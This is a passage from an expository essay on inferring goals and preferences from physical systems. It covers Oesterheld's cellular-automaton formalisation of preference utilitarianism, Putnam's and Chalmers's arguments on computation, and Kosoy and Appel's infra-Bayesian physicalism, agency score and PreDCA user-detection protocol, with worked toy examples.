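To test whether the model used this internal map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing one layer at a time, at the points where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. Replacing activity had an effect only when they replaced all the layers at once, at certain other points in the text. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about the goal's location, but not that it uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

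## Finding preferences in a world made only of cells

The methods so far start with a system that someone has already picked out, such as a mouse, a thermostat or a language model. Oesterheld starts with a complete physical description of a world in which nothing is marked as a system, and assigns preferences to every object in it. He wanted to define preference utilitarianism precisely for a purely physical world. This is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that fulfils everyone's preferences the most in total. Defining it this way required inferring goals from physics alone, and his is probably the most explicit attempt to do so.

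### Why agents should not be basic

Economists and game theorists, notably John Harsanyi, had already formalised utilitarianism. Their models start with a list of agents, give each one a utility function and add up the results. Oesterheld calls these models dualist because they place the agents outside the physical world. This suits games, whose players are outside the game and don't choose its goals. But brains follow the same physical laws as everything else, and people's preferences come from physical processes in their bodies. Such a model gives no way to determine which objects are agents or what any object's utility function is.

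He also considered every object and let the strength of its preferences vary, rather than using life, personhood or consciousness to decide which objects count. These seem very hard to define for physical systems in general, at least as properties that an object either has or lacks.

### A world of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states, with a fixed rule that determines each cell's next state. The Game of Life, in which Dennett imagined a chess computer, is one example. Oesterheld chose cellular automata because they are much easier to handle formally than modern physics. They also prevent people from relying on many intuitions developed for their own circumstances, since nobody can tell at a glance which patterns of cells are agents or what those agents prefer.

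The corridor makes a small cellular automaton. Each of its five cells is either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each cell copies the previous state of its left neighbour, except that cell 1 turns off and cell 5 stays on once it is on. If only cell 2 is on at the start, the world develops like this:

01000 → 00100 → 00010 → 00001 → 00001

This matches the token's run, but the description contains no token and no pushes. It lists only cells that turn on and off.

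In Oesterheld's definition, a world consists of a set of cells, a finite set of cell states, and a function that maps the state of the whole world to the next one. A history is the full sequence of world states. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one step. "Cell 2 is on" and "cell 2 is on and cell 5 is off" both describe structures. The cells in a structure need not be next to each other, and the structure need not last or do anything.

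### From a structure to a utility function

To work out what a newly discovered, very odd organism wants, Oesterheld suggests putting it in different situations and observing how it changes them. If some quantity rises wherever the organism is, the organism may prefer that quantity to be high. But entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder) rises almost everywhere with or without the organism, so a rise in entropy is little evidence of what the organism wants. Some goals are also too complex or specific to be plausible.

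Bayes' theorem combines these considerations:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

Here u is a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history, and str@i means that the structure exists at step i. P(u) is a simplicity prior, so it does not exclude a goal for being evil or banal.

A utility function can't produce a structure by itself, so Oesterheld defines the likelihood, P(str@i | u), by imagining an approximately rational chooser who wants to maximise u and can set the states of the structure's cells at step i. The likelihood is the probability that this chooser would pick the structure that actually exists. It is high if the structure serves u well and few alternatives serve u equally well.

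The denominator sums P(str@i | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, so that the posterior probabilities for each structure sum to 1. A meaningless structure should have most of its probability on constant utility functions, which represent having no preferences.

The evidence includes the step i because identical structures can exist in the same place at different times. Without i, these structures would all have the same utility function, so none could care about its own welfare without caring equally about the others'.

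### A toy posterior

Cells 1 to 3 can hold eight possible patterns at the start of the corridor's history, with cells 4 and 5 off. Suppose there are only two candidate utility functions. The first gives 1 for each of the next six steps in which cell 5 is on. The second represents having no preference and gives 0 to every history. If the first takes two more bits to describe than the second, its prior is 0.2 and the second's is 0.8.

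Suppose also that the chooser follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. The pattern 010 turns cell 5 on at step 3, for a total of 4, so it has a weight of e⁴, or 54.6. The weights of all eight patterns add up to about 724. A chooser who wants cell 5 on therefore picks 010 with probability 54.6/724, or 0.075, while an indifferent chooser picks it with probability 1/8, or 0.125. Bayes' theorem gives

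P(wants cell 5 on | 010) = (0.2 × 0.075) / (0.2 × 0.075 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 0.13

The table gives the results for every pattern.

| Pattern in cells 1 to 3 | Steps with cell 5 on | Likelihood if it wants cell 5 on | Likelihood if it doesn't care | Posterior for wanting cell 5 on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001, 011, 101 or 111 | 5 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 29% | 1.45 |
| 010 or 110 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 13% | 0.52 |
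| 100 | 3 | 0.028 | 0.125 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.3% | 0 |

The last column uses Oesterheld's formula for how well a history h turns out for a structure:

U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

The sum runs over all utility functions. For the pattern 010, it is 0.13 × 4 + 0.87 × 0, or 0.52.

The pattern 010 turns cell 5 on and keeps it on, but the method counts it as evidence against the goal of having cell 5 on. Everything in this world moves right, so any pattern with a cell on will eventually turn cell 5 on. A chooser who cared about cell 5 would probably have turned on cell 3, which is closer. The method therefore counts a structure as evidence for a goal only if it does better than the alternatives. Flint's definition doesn't include this comparison, so it counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system.

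The example also shows that small structures provide little evidence. An indifferent chooser picks any given pattern of n cells with probability 1/2ⁿ, so observing the pattern can multiply the odds of a goal over indifference by at most 2ⁿ. For three cells, the limit is 8. If a goal takes 20 more bits to describe than indifference, a structure needs more than 20 cells before the goal can become more probable than indifference. This seems reasonable, since we wouldn't expect a very simple object to have a complicated goal.

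Oesterheld interprets the posterior probability of a goal as the degree to which that goal is important to the structure, not as uncertainty about a hidden fact. He holds that a physical object has no "actual utility" behind the expected utility, because the structure is all that exists.

### What the imaginary chooser assumes

The method depends mostly on the chooser, and Oesterheld acknowledges that defining its choices requires a theory of rational choice, a subject philosophers still dispute. Causal decision theorists think an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, while evidential decision theorists think it should choose the act that would be the best news. He also doesn't specify what the chooser knows about the surrounding cells. In the toy example, the chooser knew that cells 4 and 5 were off and could predict everything that would follow.

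Using a chooser also equates a structure's goal with what the structure is good for. Oesterheld does this deliberately, because the chooser provides a process that could have generated the data. But a chooser who wanted water to stay in a bottle would pick a bottle cap over nearly any other arrangement of the same matter, so the method is likely to assign the cap that goal, which is the result Filan objected to.

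The opposite problem arises for people who are bad at getting what they want. Someone who wanted a chess game to be won would choose a strong player, so a weak player's brain is poor evidence that the player wants to win. Random mistakes may not matter much if we assume the chooser is only approximately rational. But a systematic mistake could still make the brain look better suited to some other goal, which would bring back Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty.

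### Adding up every structure

To calculate the welfare of a whole history, Oesterheld adds up the expected utilities of all structures at all steps:

Σ over steps i, Σ over structures at step i, Σ over utility functions u, of P(u | str@i) × u(h)

He doesn't need a list of agents because he expects irrelevant structures to be indifferent. At each step, the corridor contains 31 structures, one for each non-empty set of cells. Sixteen of them include cell 2, so if cell 2 is on, the "token" is part of all 16.

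Oesterheld warned that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. He thought this was hard to check because nobody can compute the formula, but simple cases suggest that the worry is justified. For example, if a block of 1,000 cells is entirely off, a chooser who wanted the block to be empty would almost certainly pick this pattern, whereas an indifferent chooser would pick it with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. If "this block is empty" takes 30 more bits to describe than not caring, the posterior odds are still about 2⁹⁷⁰ to 1 in favour of the goal. The formula would therefore treat the empty block as an agent with a satisfied preference for being empty.

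Overlapping structures make this worse. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (Tomasik, 2015) considers adding up the welfare of every subset of the universe. If the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, it has 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ subsets. One is a person's body, another is the same body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of the forehead, and astronomically many others are further variations. Intuitively, these are all the same individual.

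Oesterheld's formula counts an agent and the same agent plus some irrelevant cells as separate structures. If the extra cells make no difference to a goal, their pattern is equally improbable whether or not the chooser has that goal, so including them leaves the posterior unchanged. Each additional irrelevant cell in the world therefore doubles the number of structures that have the same goal. In a world of 1,000 cells, a 100-cell agent is part of 2⁹⁰⁰ structures, while a 10-cell agent is part of 2⁹⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷ times as many. Even if the smaller agent had only a one-in-a-million chance of caring about anything, it could easily outweigh the larger one.

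Tomasik discusses several remedies. Counting only connected regions would exclude a system made of half of one person's brain and half of another's, but not the body with some air attached. Counting only the smallest region that matches a template for some kind of experience would exclude the air, though he worries that there might be an astronomical number of templates. He found none of them particularly promising, and for the time being he kept picking out the most obvious individuals by hand. The smallest-region rule might reduce the repeated counting in Oesterheld's sum, but an empty block would still count as an agent.

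Constant utility functions cause a subtler problem. Oesterheld calls them irrelevant to decisions, but they can matter when a decision changes which structures exist. For example, if an indifferent structure's utility function assigns 7 to every history, creating more such structures raises the total. Avoiding this would require setting all constant functions to zero, as in the toy example.

### Scale and infinite sums

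Doubling a structure's utility function doesn't change its preferences, but it doubles their weight in the total. Oesterheld sets this problem aside, hoping that inferring everyone's utility function by the same procedure is fair enough. Under a simplicity prior, however, a program that multiplies a utility function by 10¹⁰⁰ might need only 20 extra bits, so its prior probability falls by a factor of about a million while the utilities grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Larger multipliers would add still more, and the expected utility of even a single structure could fail to converge to a finite number.

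He mentions that restricting utilities to between 0 and 1 would avoid infinite utilities and allow a common scale. This solves the problem of large multipliers, but it also lets an empty block score as highly as a person who gets everything they want.

The total utility of all structures may be infinite even if each structure's utility is small, because the history never ends and the grid may have infinitely many cells. The total can also depend on the order in which the utilities are added. Oesterheld proposes comparing two histories by subtracting the terms of one sum from those of the other and checking whether the differences add up to a positive number. If this gives no clear answer, he suggests that the histories may be incomparable or about equally good.

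### Incomputability and complete information

Nobody can apply the formula exactly, even to a simulated cellular automaton, because it covers every structure and every utility function and uses Solomonoff's incomputable prior. Applying it to the real world would also require translating the definitions into the laws of physics and then having complete information about every particle.

These obstacles matter less for a definition than for a practical method, because a definition can explain what it means for an object to have a goal even if nobody can calculate the answer. But Oesterheld points out that incomputability also makes the definition hard to evaluate, since it may have absurd consequences that nobody has found. He presents the proposal as a first step that others might revise or discard.

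### Where the preferences are

The writer niplav (2023) distinguishes two problems for any form of preference utilitarianism. The identification problem is determining which physical structures have preferences, and the location problem is finding where in a structure those preferences are. On a purely behavioural view, every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium has apparently achieved them. niplav considers this result nonsensical.

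Oesterheld's comparison with alternatives partly answers this objection. Almost any arrangement of gas in a closed box will spread out evenly, so someone who wanted an even spread would have no reason to choose one arrangement over another. Reaching equilibrium is therefore little evidence that the gas prefers it. The objection still applies to states that few arrangements would produce, such as the empty block.

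niplav also points out that evolution is arguably enough like an agent to have preferences, but that this would not oblige anyone to devote resources to copying DNA. The example is awkward for a method based on an imaginary chooser. An animal's body is very well suited to spreading its genes, so a chooser with that goal might well pick it. The posterior could then favour reproduction over anything the animal seems to want, as Christiano feared when he considered what the human brain optimises.

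Looking only at people doesn't solve the location problem, because we would still need to know which computations in the brain are the preferences. Inferring preferences from choices would bring back the problem of separating what people want from the mistakes they make. Oesterheld's construction assigns the utility function to the whole pattern of cells, including any that have nothing to do with wanting, rather than locating a preference within the pattern.

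His total also includes the preferences of every structure that ever exists. niplav imagines a preference that as many physical copies of itself exist as possible. Anyone who tried to maximise the total might fill the world with structures that have this preference, or with whichever structures are easiest to satisfy.

### From preferences to happiness

A person's wish can come true without their ever finding out. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes a classic debate among utilitarians about whether to value fulfilled preferences or happiness. In *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), Oesterheld adapted his formula to a version of the second view, in which happiness means believing that one's preferences are fulfilled:

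H(a@i) = Σ P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a]

The goals come from the same posterior as before, but with the utility of the actual history replaced by E[u(h) | a], the average utility of the histories in which an agent in this physical state might exist. The idea is that an agent's state contains a belief if agents usually get into that state by learning that the belief is true.

His example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read about it, studied statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her brain contains traces of all this. Suppose that her utility is 1 if the environment is in good condition and 0 otherwise, and that brains like hers occur in histories with a good environment only one time in ten. Her happiness is then 0.1. If the environment is actually in good condition, the original formula gives her a welfare of 1, although she believes the environment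 is in bad condition. Calculating her happiness requires a probability for each possible history, so the observer must choose another prior.

Oesterheld raises several objections himself. The formula assumes that an agent knows everything an ideal reasoner could deduce from its physical state. A person's cells might show that she will live to be 90, for example, but she can't read them. People also misuse the information they do have. A driver might know statistics that imply a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a car crash next year, but think he is better than average and put his own chance at 0.0001 per cent. He would then be happier than the formula implies.

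The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, whereas winning the lottery seems to make people much happier at first than years later. Measuring changes in belief might fix this, but it would require identifying which earlier structure was the same person. Another option is to give more weight to the beliefs an agent is currently thinking about.

To avoid crediting people with knowledge hidden in their cells, Oesterheld suggests ignoring irrelevant physical details and considering only the algorithm that an organism implements. He thinks this might also help observers infer preferences better. But an observer would then have to decide which computations a piece of matter performs, which he acknowledges is difficult.

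## Finding the program that physics runs, and scoring its goals

Oesterheld's suggestion works only if there is a fact about which algorithm a piece of matter implements. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program. If he was right, even a rock runs programs with many different goals.

### Putnam's rock

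A rock lying in the sun gets slightly warmer every minute, so it is never in the same state twice. We can therefore label its states in the first, third and fifth minutes "right" and its states in the second, fourth and sixth minutes "left". Under this labelling, the rock has gone through the outputs of a program that alternates between "right" and "left" in the correct order, and the laws of physics took it from each state to the next. A different labelling would make the same six states correspond to six moves by a chess computer.

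David Chalmers replied in 1996 that one matching sequence is not enough. The mapping from physical states to program states must support counterfactuals, meaning it must also hold for states the object never reached and inputs it never received. If a cloud had cooled the rock in the third minute, nothing would have ensured that its next state was labelled "left". A program that pushes the token towards food must also push left if someone moves the food to cell 1, but moving the food would not affect the rock.

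Chalmers found that this condition is still too weak for programs without inputs, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it could meet it for any such program. He therefore also required a program's state to have several parts, each matched to a separate part of the object, like the memory cells of a computer.

These conditions help an observer judge a proposed mapping, but they don't identify the program's goal. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has tried to develop a single theory that covers both steps.

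### From scoring policies to scoring programs

Kosoy began with the question of how to measure a program's intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined a measure for policies, which Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, use as a starting point. In simplified notation, it is

V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum is over computable environments ν. K(ν) is the description length of ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, achieves the highest possible score by maximising expected reward using Solomonoff's prior.

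In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy points out that this measure depends heavily on the programming language. For example, someone could design a language in which the one-digit program "1" produces a particular environment and every other environment needs a program that starts with eleven zeros. The first environment would have a weight of 1/2 and all the others together less than 1/1,000, so a policy's score would be roughly half of what it earned in that first environment.

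The measure also treats reward as one of the agent's inputs, so it can't identify a system's goals. Like most theories of rational choice, it models the agent as separate from the world.

Kosoy's updateless intelligence metric was an early attempt to treat the agent as part of the world. She scored every program that could run on a fixed "robot", an abstract computing device with inputs and outputs, but someone still had to specify the robot. The metric drew on updateless decision theory, which evaluates a whole policy in advance rather than each action in light of the latest evidence.

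### The cost of a boundary

The boundary between agent and world also distorts the agent's own reasoning. Physicists describe the world in terms of particles and fields, but some agents can only make hypotheses about their own observations, such as the pixels from a camera. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that such an agent must add bridge rules, which translate between physical quantities and what the agent sees. These rules can be far more complicated than the laws of physics.

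Her example is a towel thrown over an AI's camera. For an agent that thinks in pixels, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event. So the hypothesis that a physical constant changes when every pixel goes black is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that physics always works normally. In terms of particles, a towel covering one particular camera is a complicated event, and it would be absurd for the laws of physics to depend on it.

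Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to avoid this problem. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside. An agent that knows its own source code searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. An observer can search for other programs in the same way. Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring had made an earlier attempt to embed an agent in its world, but that their solution had problems and they had not taken it much further.

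### Judging by the worst case

The "infra-Bayesian" in the name refers to a way of handling ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian agent represents its beliefs with a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

Suppose an agent sees one bit a day and has no idea what determines the bits on odd-numbered days. Someone offers it a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the next odd-day bit is a 1. A Bayesian agent that treats its ignorance as a 50 per cent chance of a 1 expects to gain 0.1, so it accepts. An infra-Bayesian agent that allows every probability from 0 to 1 expects to lose 0.4 in the worst case, so it declines.

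If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least its worst-case utility over the set. It would lose this guarantee if it averaged the set back into a single distribution. A Bayesian has no such guarantee when none of its hypotheses is true. Kosoy told Filan that a Bayesian with no correct hypothesis about the odd-day bits may even fail to learn a simple pattern in the even-day bits.

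An agent that is part of the universe can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself, so it will often be in this position. The theory also needs sets of distributions because of how it tests whether the universe is running a program. The observer asks what would differ if the program had a different output. Someone already certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't ask this about a program that adds 2 and 2, and an observer using this method with ordinary probability theory would conclude that almost every program is always running.

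### The bridge transform

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a set of probability distributions over pairs. Each pair consists of a table of outputs, which lists what every program would return, and a state of the physical world. The hypothesis can therefore express a connection between the two, such as "if this program returns 1, the lamp is on".

Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and adds a third element, the set of all tables that are physically indistinguishable from the actual one. If every table in this set gives the same output for a program, the universe contains the information about what that program outputs, and the theory counts the program as running. If the outputs differ, the program need not be running.

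The definition tests any distribution over the three elements by replacing the actual table with other tables and keeping only the cases in which nothing in the physical world distinguishes the new table from the actual one. The original hypothesis must still allow the remaining probabilities. If it doesn't, the physical world contained more information about the programs than the distribution implied.

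The simplest case is a single program that returns 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program returns 1 and with probability 0.2 if it returns 0. When the program isn't running, changing its output can't change the lamp. The lamp can therefore be on without the program running at most 20 per cent of the time, because it is on only that often when the output is 0. It can be off without the program running at most 10 per cent of the time, because it is off only that often when the output is 1. Together these make at most 30 per cent, so the program runs at least 70 per cent of the time. In general, this minimum is the total variation distance between the distributions for the two outputs, which for a lamp is the difference between the two probabilities of its being on.

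| What the lamp does | Chance it is on if the output is 1 | Chance it is on if the output is 0 | Minimum probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shows the opposite | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Usually shows the output | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Ignores the output | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The lamp that shows the opposite of the output counts just as much as the one that shows the output, so the observer doesn't have to choose a correct labelling. Putnam's rock is like the lamp that is unaffected by the output. The rock's temperature would be the same whatever move the chess computer played, and relabelling the rock's states can't change that.

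However, the problem of labelling partly returns in the choice of hypothesis. An observer could contrive a hypothesis in which the rock's temperature depends on the chess computer's moves, so that the real moves produce the real temperatures. It would fit the rock perfectly, and only its length would count against it, because it has to include the arbitrary table that Putnam's labelling used. A simplicity prior therefore helps to exclude arbitrary labellings, which Chalmers relied on his conditions to do.

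The observer also has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before combining them. Suppose the observer thinks the lamp is equally likely to show the program's output or its opposite. The program is running under both hypotheses. But if the observer combines them first, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whatever the program returns, and the evidence that the program is running disappears.

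### Facts about programs, not machinery

The transform identifies which facts about computations the universe contains, which can differ from the programs it runs in the usual sense. One critic imagined a program that searches for a model of a theory, a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. A second program simulates a room in which a computer gives a person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory, and returns whether the person screamed. A theory with a model contains no contradiction, so if one of the two searches is sure to succeed in time, the programs return opposite answers. A computer that runs only the first program therefore also contains the output of the second.

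Kosoy replied that this does not put a suffering person inside the first computer. Simulating a person would involve many other computations, including everything the person does before the result arrives, and the first computer contains no information about those. Her reply deals with the example, but it confirms that the theory can't distinguish running a program A from running a program B whose outputs are known to determine A's. The theory also doesn't define how many copies of a program are running.

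For goal inference, this matters most when two systems behave identically for different reasons, like the two versions of Alice at the poker table. To tell them apart, Kosoy gives each agent access to a computer and treats what the agent chooses to run on it as part of its policy. She compares the calculations an agent runs to conscious thoughts. An Alice who wants money runs a calculation about the cards, while an Alice who wants to flatter Bob runs one about his confidence. The observer should attribute such a calculation to Alice only if the transform finds it in the physical world. But someone still has to specify which events in her brain count as using the computer.

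### Scoring a program's goal

Once the observer has found a program, the next step is to ask how well it serves each candidate goal. Kosoy's agency score, g, compares the program's policy with policies drawn at random:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

Here G is the program, G* is the policy it follows, U is the candidate utility function, and π is a policy drawn from a prior over policies. U(π) is the expected utility if G followed π instead. If one policy in eight does at least as well as G's own, the score is 3 bits. The score resembles Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes. Like Oesterheld's likelihood, it compares the system with alternatives.

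The score alone favours goals made to fit the behaviour, so the weight of each goal also depends on its description length, K(U):

weight of U = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

Dividing each weight by the total over all utility functions turns the weights into probabilities. Each extra bit of score doubles a goal's weight, and each extra bit of description length halves it. The highest value of g(G | U) − K(U) measures how agent-like the program is.

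As a longer example, suppose the token starts in cell 2 of the five-cell corridor and pushes right 20 times. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of 20 pushes, and for now they all have equal prior probability. The description lengths in the table are assumptions.

| Candidate goal | Bits to describe | Share of sequences that do at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many steps as possible in cell 5 | 10 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰, or 1,024 |
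| No preference | 2 | all | 1/4 |
| Match a list of these 20 pushes | 23 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 1/8 |
| Never be in cell 1 | 10 | about 1 in 8 | about 1/128 |
| As few steps as possible in cell 5 | 11 | all | 1/2,048 |

The goal of being in cell 5 scores 20 bits and takes 10 bits to write down, so its weight is 2¹⁰. The list also scores 20 bits, because only one sequence matches it. But it takes 20 bits to write down the pushes and, on this assumption, another 3 to turn them into a utility function, so the list takes slightly more bits to write down than it scores.

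The score also distinguishes a goal from its opposite. The token spends as many steps in cell 5 as possible, so every other sequence would avoid cell 5 at least as well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Kosoy excludes the anti-rational planner by assuming that a system is good at achieving its goals. This assumption is reasonable, but it is normative and can't be derived from observation.

It fails when mistakes are systematic. If the token's goal is cell 5 but it always pushes left from cell 4, it never gets there. Every possible sequence of pushes then serves that goal at least as well as the token's own, so the goal scores zero. The goal "be in cell 3 or 4" gets the full 20 bits, because only the token's own sequence spends all 20 steps there. Kosoy accepts that an imperfect agent's utility function may be somewhat ambiguous, and suspects that the ambiguity could be settled arbitrarily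 or with a cautious rule. But in this example the scores clearly favour the wrong goal.

### The prior over policies

Because the table made every sequence equally likely, the method would reach the strange conclusion that a simple device that always pushes right has a strong desire to push right. The goal "push right as often as possible" also earns 20 bits, but it might take only 8 to describe, since it doesn't need a list. Its weight would then be 2¹², four times that of the goal of being in cell 5.

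One reader raised the same problem for people. Over a long enough life, a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of their brain. A utility function that rewards acting exactly as that brain would act then gains more bits than it takes to describe, and it could outweigh everything the person seems to want.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior over policies instead. If "always push right" takes 5 bits, its prior probability is 1/32, so no goal can give the token more than 5 bits. The weight of being in cell 5 falls to 1/32 or less, and the weight of pushing right to 1/8 or less. Having no preference now has the highest weight, at 1/4, so the token no longer looks like an agent. The reader's example also fails under this prior, because a goal that contains the whole policy can never give more bits than the policy's length.

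But a simplicity prior based only on length causes a problem at the other extreme, with perfect agents. "Choose the best action for this goal, given these beliefs" is a short description of even the best policy. The description of a perfect agent's policy is therefore hardly longer than that of its goal and beliefs, and its score can't rise far above their combined length.

In earlier work on a similar measure, Kosoy proposed penalizing programs for the computation they use as well as for their length. A program that finds the right policy by searching through 2²⁰ possibilities then gets about the same total penalty as one that stores the 20-bit answer. This means a goal can have a short description while every policy that serves it well has a high penalty, as we would expect of skilled behaviour. However, the observer has to choose how heavily to penalize time and memory. Kosoy later concluded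 that a version without the computation penalty could also work, because Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable and no program could act perfectly on it.

An observer must also decide which beliefs to attribute to the program, since expected utility depends on them. Kosoy's earlier measure penalises beliefs that differ from Solomonoff's prior. This discourages an observer from explaining the token's behaviour with an invented belief, such as that a single left push would be fatal.

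Kosoy sees this approach as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes them as concluding that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible, and says she argues the opposite. She conjectured that a policy with a high enough score has a well-defined goal, in the sense that acting on any other goal that fits it equally well would lose almost no utility. She later came to think her formal statement was false, although another version might hold. Even a correct version would apply only to highly capable agents, whereas the difficulty of inferring people's goals comes mainly from their mistakes.

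### Goals about things nobody sees

AIXI's goal depends only on what it observes, but people also care about things they will never see. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of the number of people who suffer from malaria. A utility function for such a goal can't be defined on the physical states in Kosoy and Appel's theory, because each hypothesis may describe those states differently. One might describe a world of atoms and another quantum fields.

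They therefore define utility functions over computations, which are the same in every hypothesis. For a selfish agent, the relevant computation is its own program running on its experiences. For an agent that wants gliders (small moving patterns in the Game of Life), it is the program that runs the Game of Life. An agent that wants diamonds needs a program that simulates a theory of physics that defines "diamond". It counts a diamond as real if the universe contains a computation of a history that includes that diamond.

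This allows an observer to attribute the same goal to a system whatever the fundamental laws turn out to be, but it requires everything of value to be a computation. Kosoy and Appel thought human preferences would meet this requirement, with an implicit theory of people in our brains taking the place of a theory of diamonds. They had no solution for a theory of physics that involves chance.

### Finding a machine's user

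Kosoy designed PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") around these tools, and later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. It is a proposed protocol for an AI that has to work out who its user is and what that user wants, without anyone telling it.

The AI first looks for its precursors. A program is a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from ever running by following a different policy. The person who pressed the start button qualifies, but so does a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Several programs could account for the same person's behaviour, so the AI picks the one with the highest g(G | U) − K(U).

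The AI then has to pick out the user from among the precursors. One of Kosoy's ideas is to measure how closely each precursor interacts with the AI. The AI calculates how much information about its actions would reach the precursor, and how quickly, if it acted at random. It makes the same calculation in the other direction. A user reading the AI's screen gets nearly all the information about its actions almost at once, while someone far away gets little of it or gets it late.

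Finally, the AI uses the goal weights to infer the user's utility function and acts on it. If there are several users, it combines their utility functions. It considers the user only as they were before it started running, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

The definition of a precursor gives no answer when a hypothesis makes it certain that an engineer builds the AI, because supposing that she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also consulting vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. Her main concerns included other possible flaws in this definition, the difficulty of classifying precursors, and the fact that a confident AI would defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function required.

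The protocol also has the same problem with systematic mistakes. If a user's biases resemble the token's fault in cell 4, the AI will work hard towards a goal that the user doesn't have.

### Monotonicity

The most serious objection to the theory concerns the goals it can represent. Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle requires that an agent never become worse off because the universe runs more computations.

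Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe might run the agent's program in neither room, in one of them or in both. Under the principle, running it in neither room must be the worst case and running it in both must be the best. The agent may prefer one room to the other, but it can't prefer non-existence to being in either. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For an agent that cares about the whole world, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything.

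This follows from the way the bridge transform handles ignorance. The transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical world could always reveal more computations. Suppose someone wants to prevent a certain kind of suffering. Because she judges by the worst case, she must assume that the suffering is already happening somewhere, whatever she does. She therefore makes the same choices she would make if she had no wish to prevent it.

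People clearly have such wishes, since they can imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than no world at all. An observer using the theory to infer their goals would have to attribute other goals to them.

Kosoy and Appel offered several possible explanations. The one they found most plausible was that only a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, and people aren't perfect physicalists because evolution never required it. Another was that nobody can be sure what follows death, so even an agent that obeys the principle might not rank dying last. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, or that we should accept its odd consequences. The first explanation is the most damaging for goal inference, because the theory would then describe ideal agents and not the people whose goals we want to know.

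They knew they could easily avoid the principle by keeping only the possibilities in which the fewest computations are running. But then learning more about the world would no longer reliably narrow down which computations are running, and they expected this to interfere with learning. A later, non-monotonic version of the theory drops the principle, so an agent can prefer fewer computations to more. This removes the direct conflict with human preferences, but the observer's other choices remain.

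### No worked case

Nobody seems to have used the theory to calculate the goal of a realistic system, even one as simple as a bacterium. Description length is uncomputable, and the score requires the expected utility of every policy under every hypothesis in the prior. Kosoy and Appel's original proofs also covered only finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and her colleagues have since published results on online learning and on decisions under sets of distributions. These results could support the theory's foundations, but they don't test whether it can infer goals.

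The worked examples are about as simple as the lamp and the token, and changing the prior over policies reversed the token's result. To infer a person's goals, an observer would have to choose that prior without already knowing the answer. Kosoy and Appel's theory does specify everything the observer must supply, including the hypotheses about physics, the prior over policies and the programming language, so two observers who disagreed about a goal could at least find out which of these choices caused the disagreement.

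## Systems with several goals inside them

Kosoy's method looks for the goal that a program serves best, which assumes there is one goal to find. A committee, a firm, an ant colony or a person with conflicting desires may not have a single goal. A method could return one goal for the whole, a separate goal for each part, or a compromise between the parts. Oesterheld's formula avoids this choice by giving a utility function to the committee, to each member and to every other collection of cells, but it counts the same preferences many times.

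A system may also have a goal that none of its parts has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a termite colony building a mound. No single termite need have the goal of building the mound, but attributing that goal to the colony could predict its behaviour very well. Some philosophers hold a similar view of firms. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the corporation as an agent in its own right, and cites Christian List's definition of an agent as something that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and that can act on both.

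### Wei Dai's master-slave model

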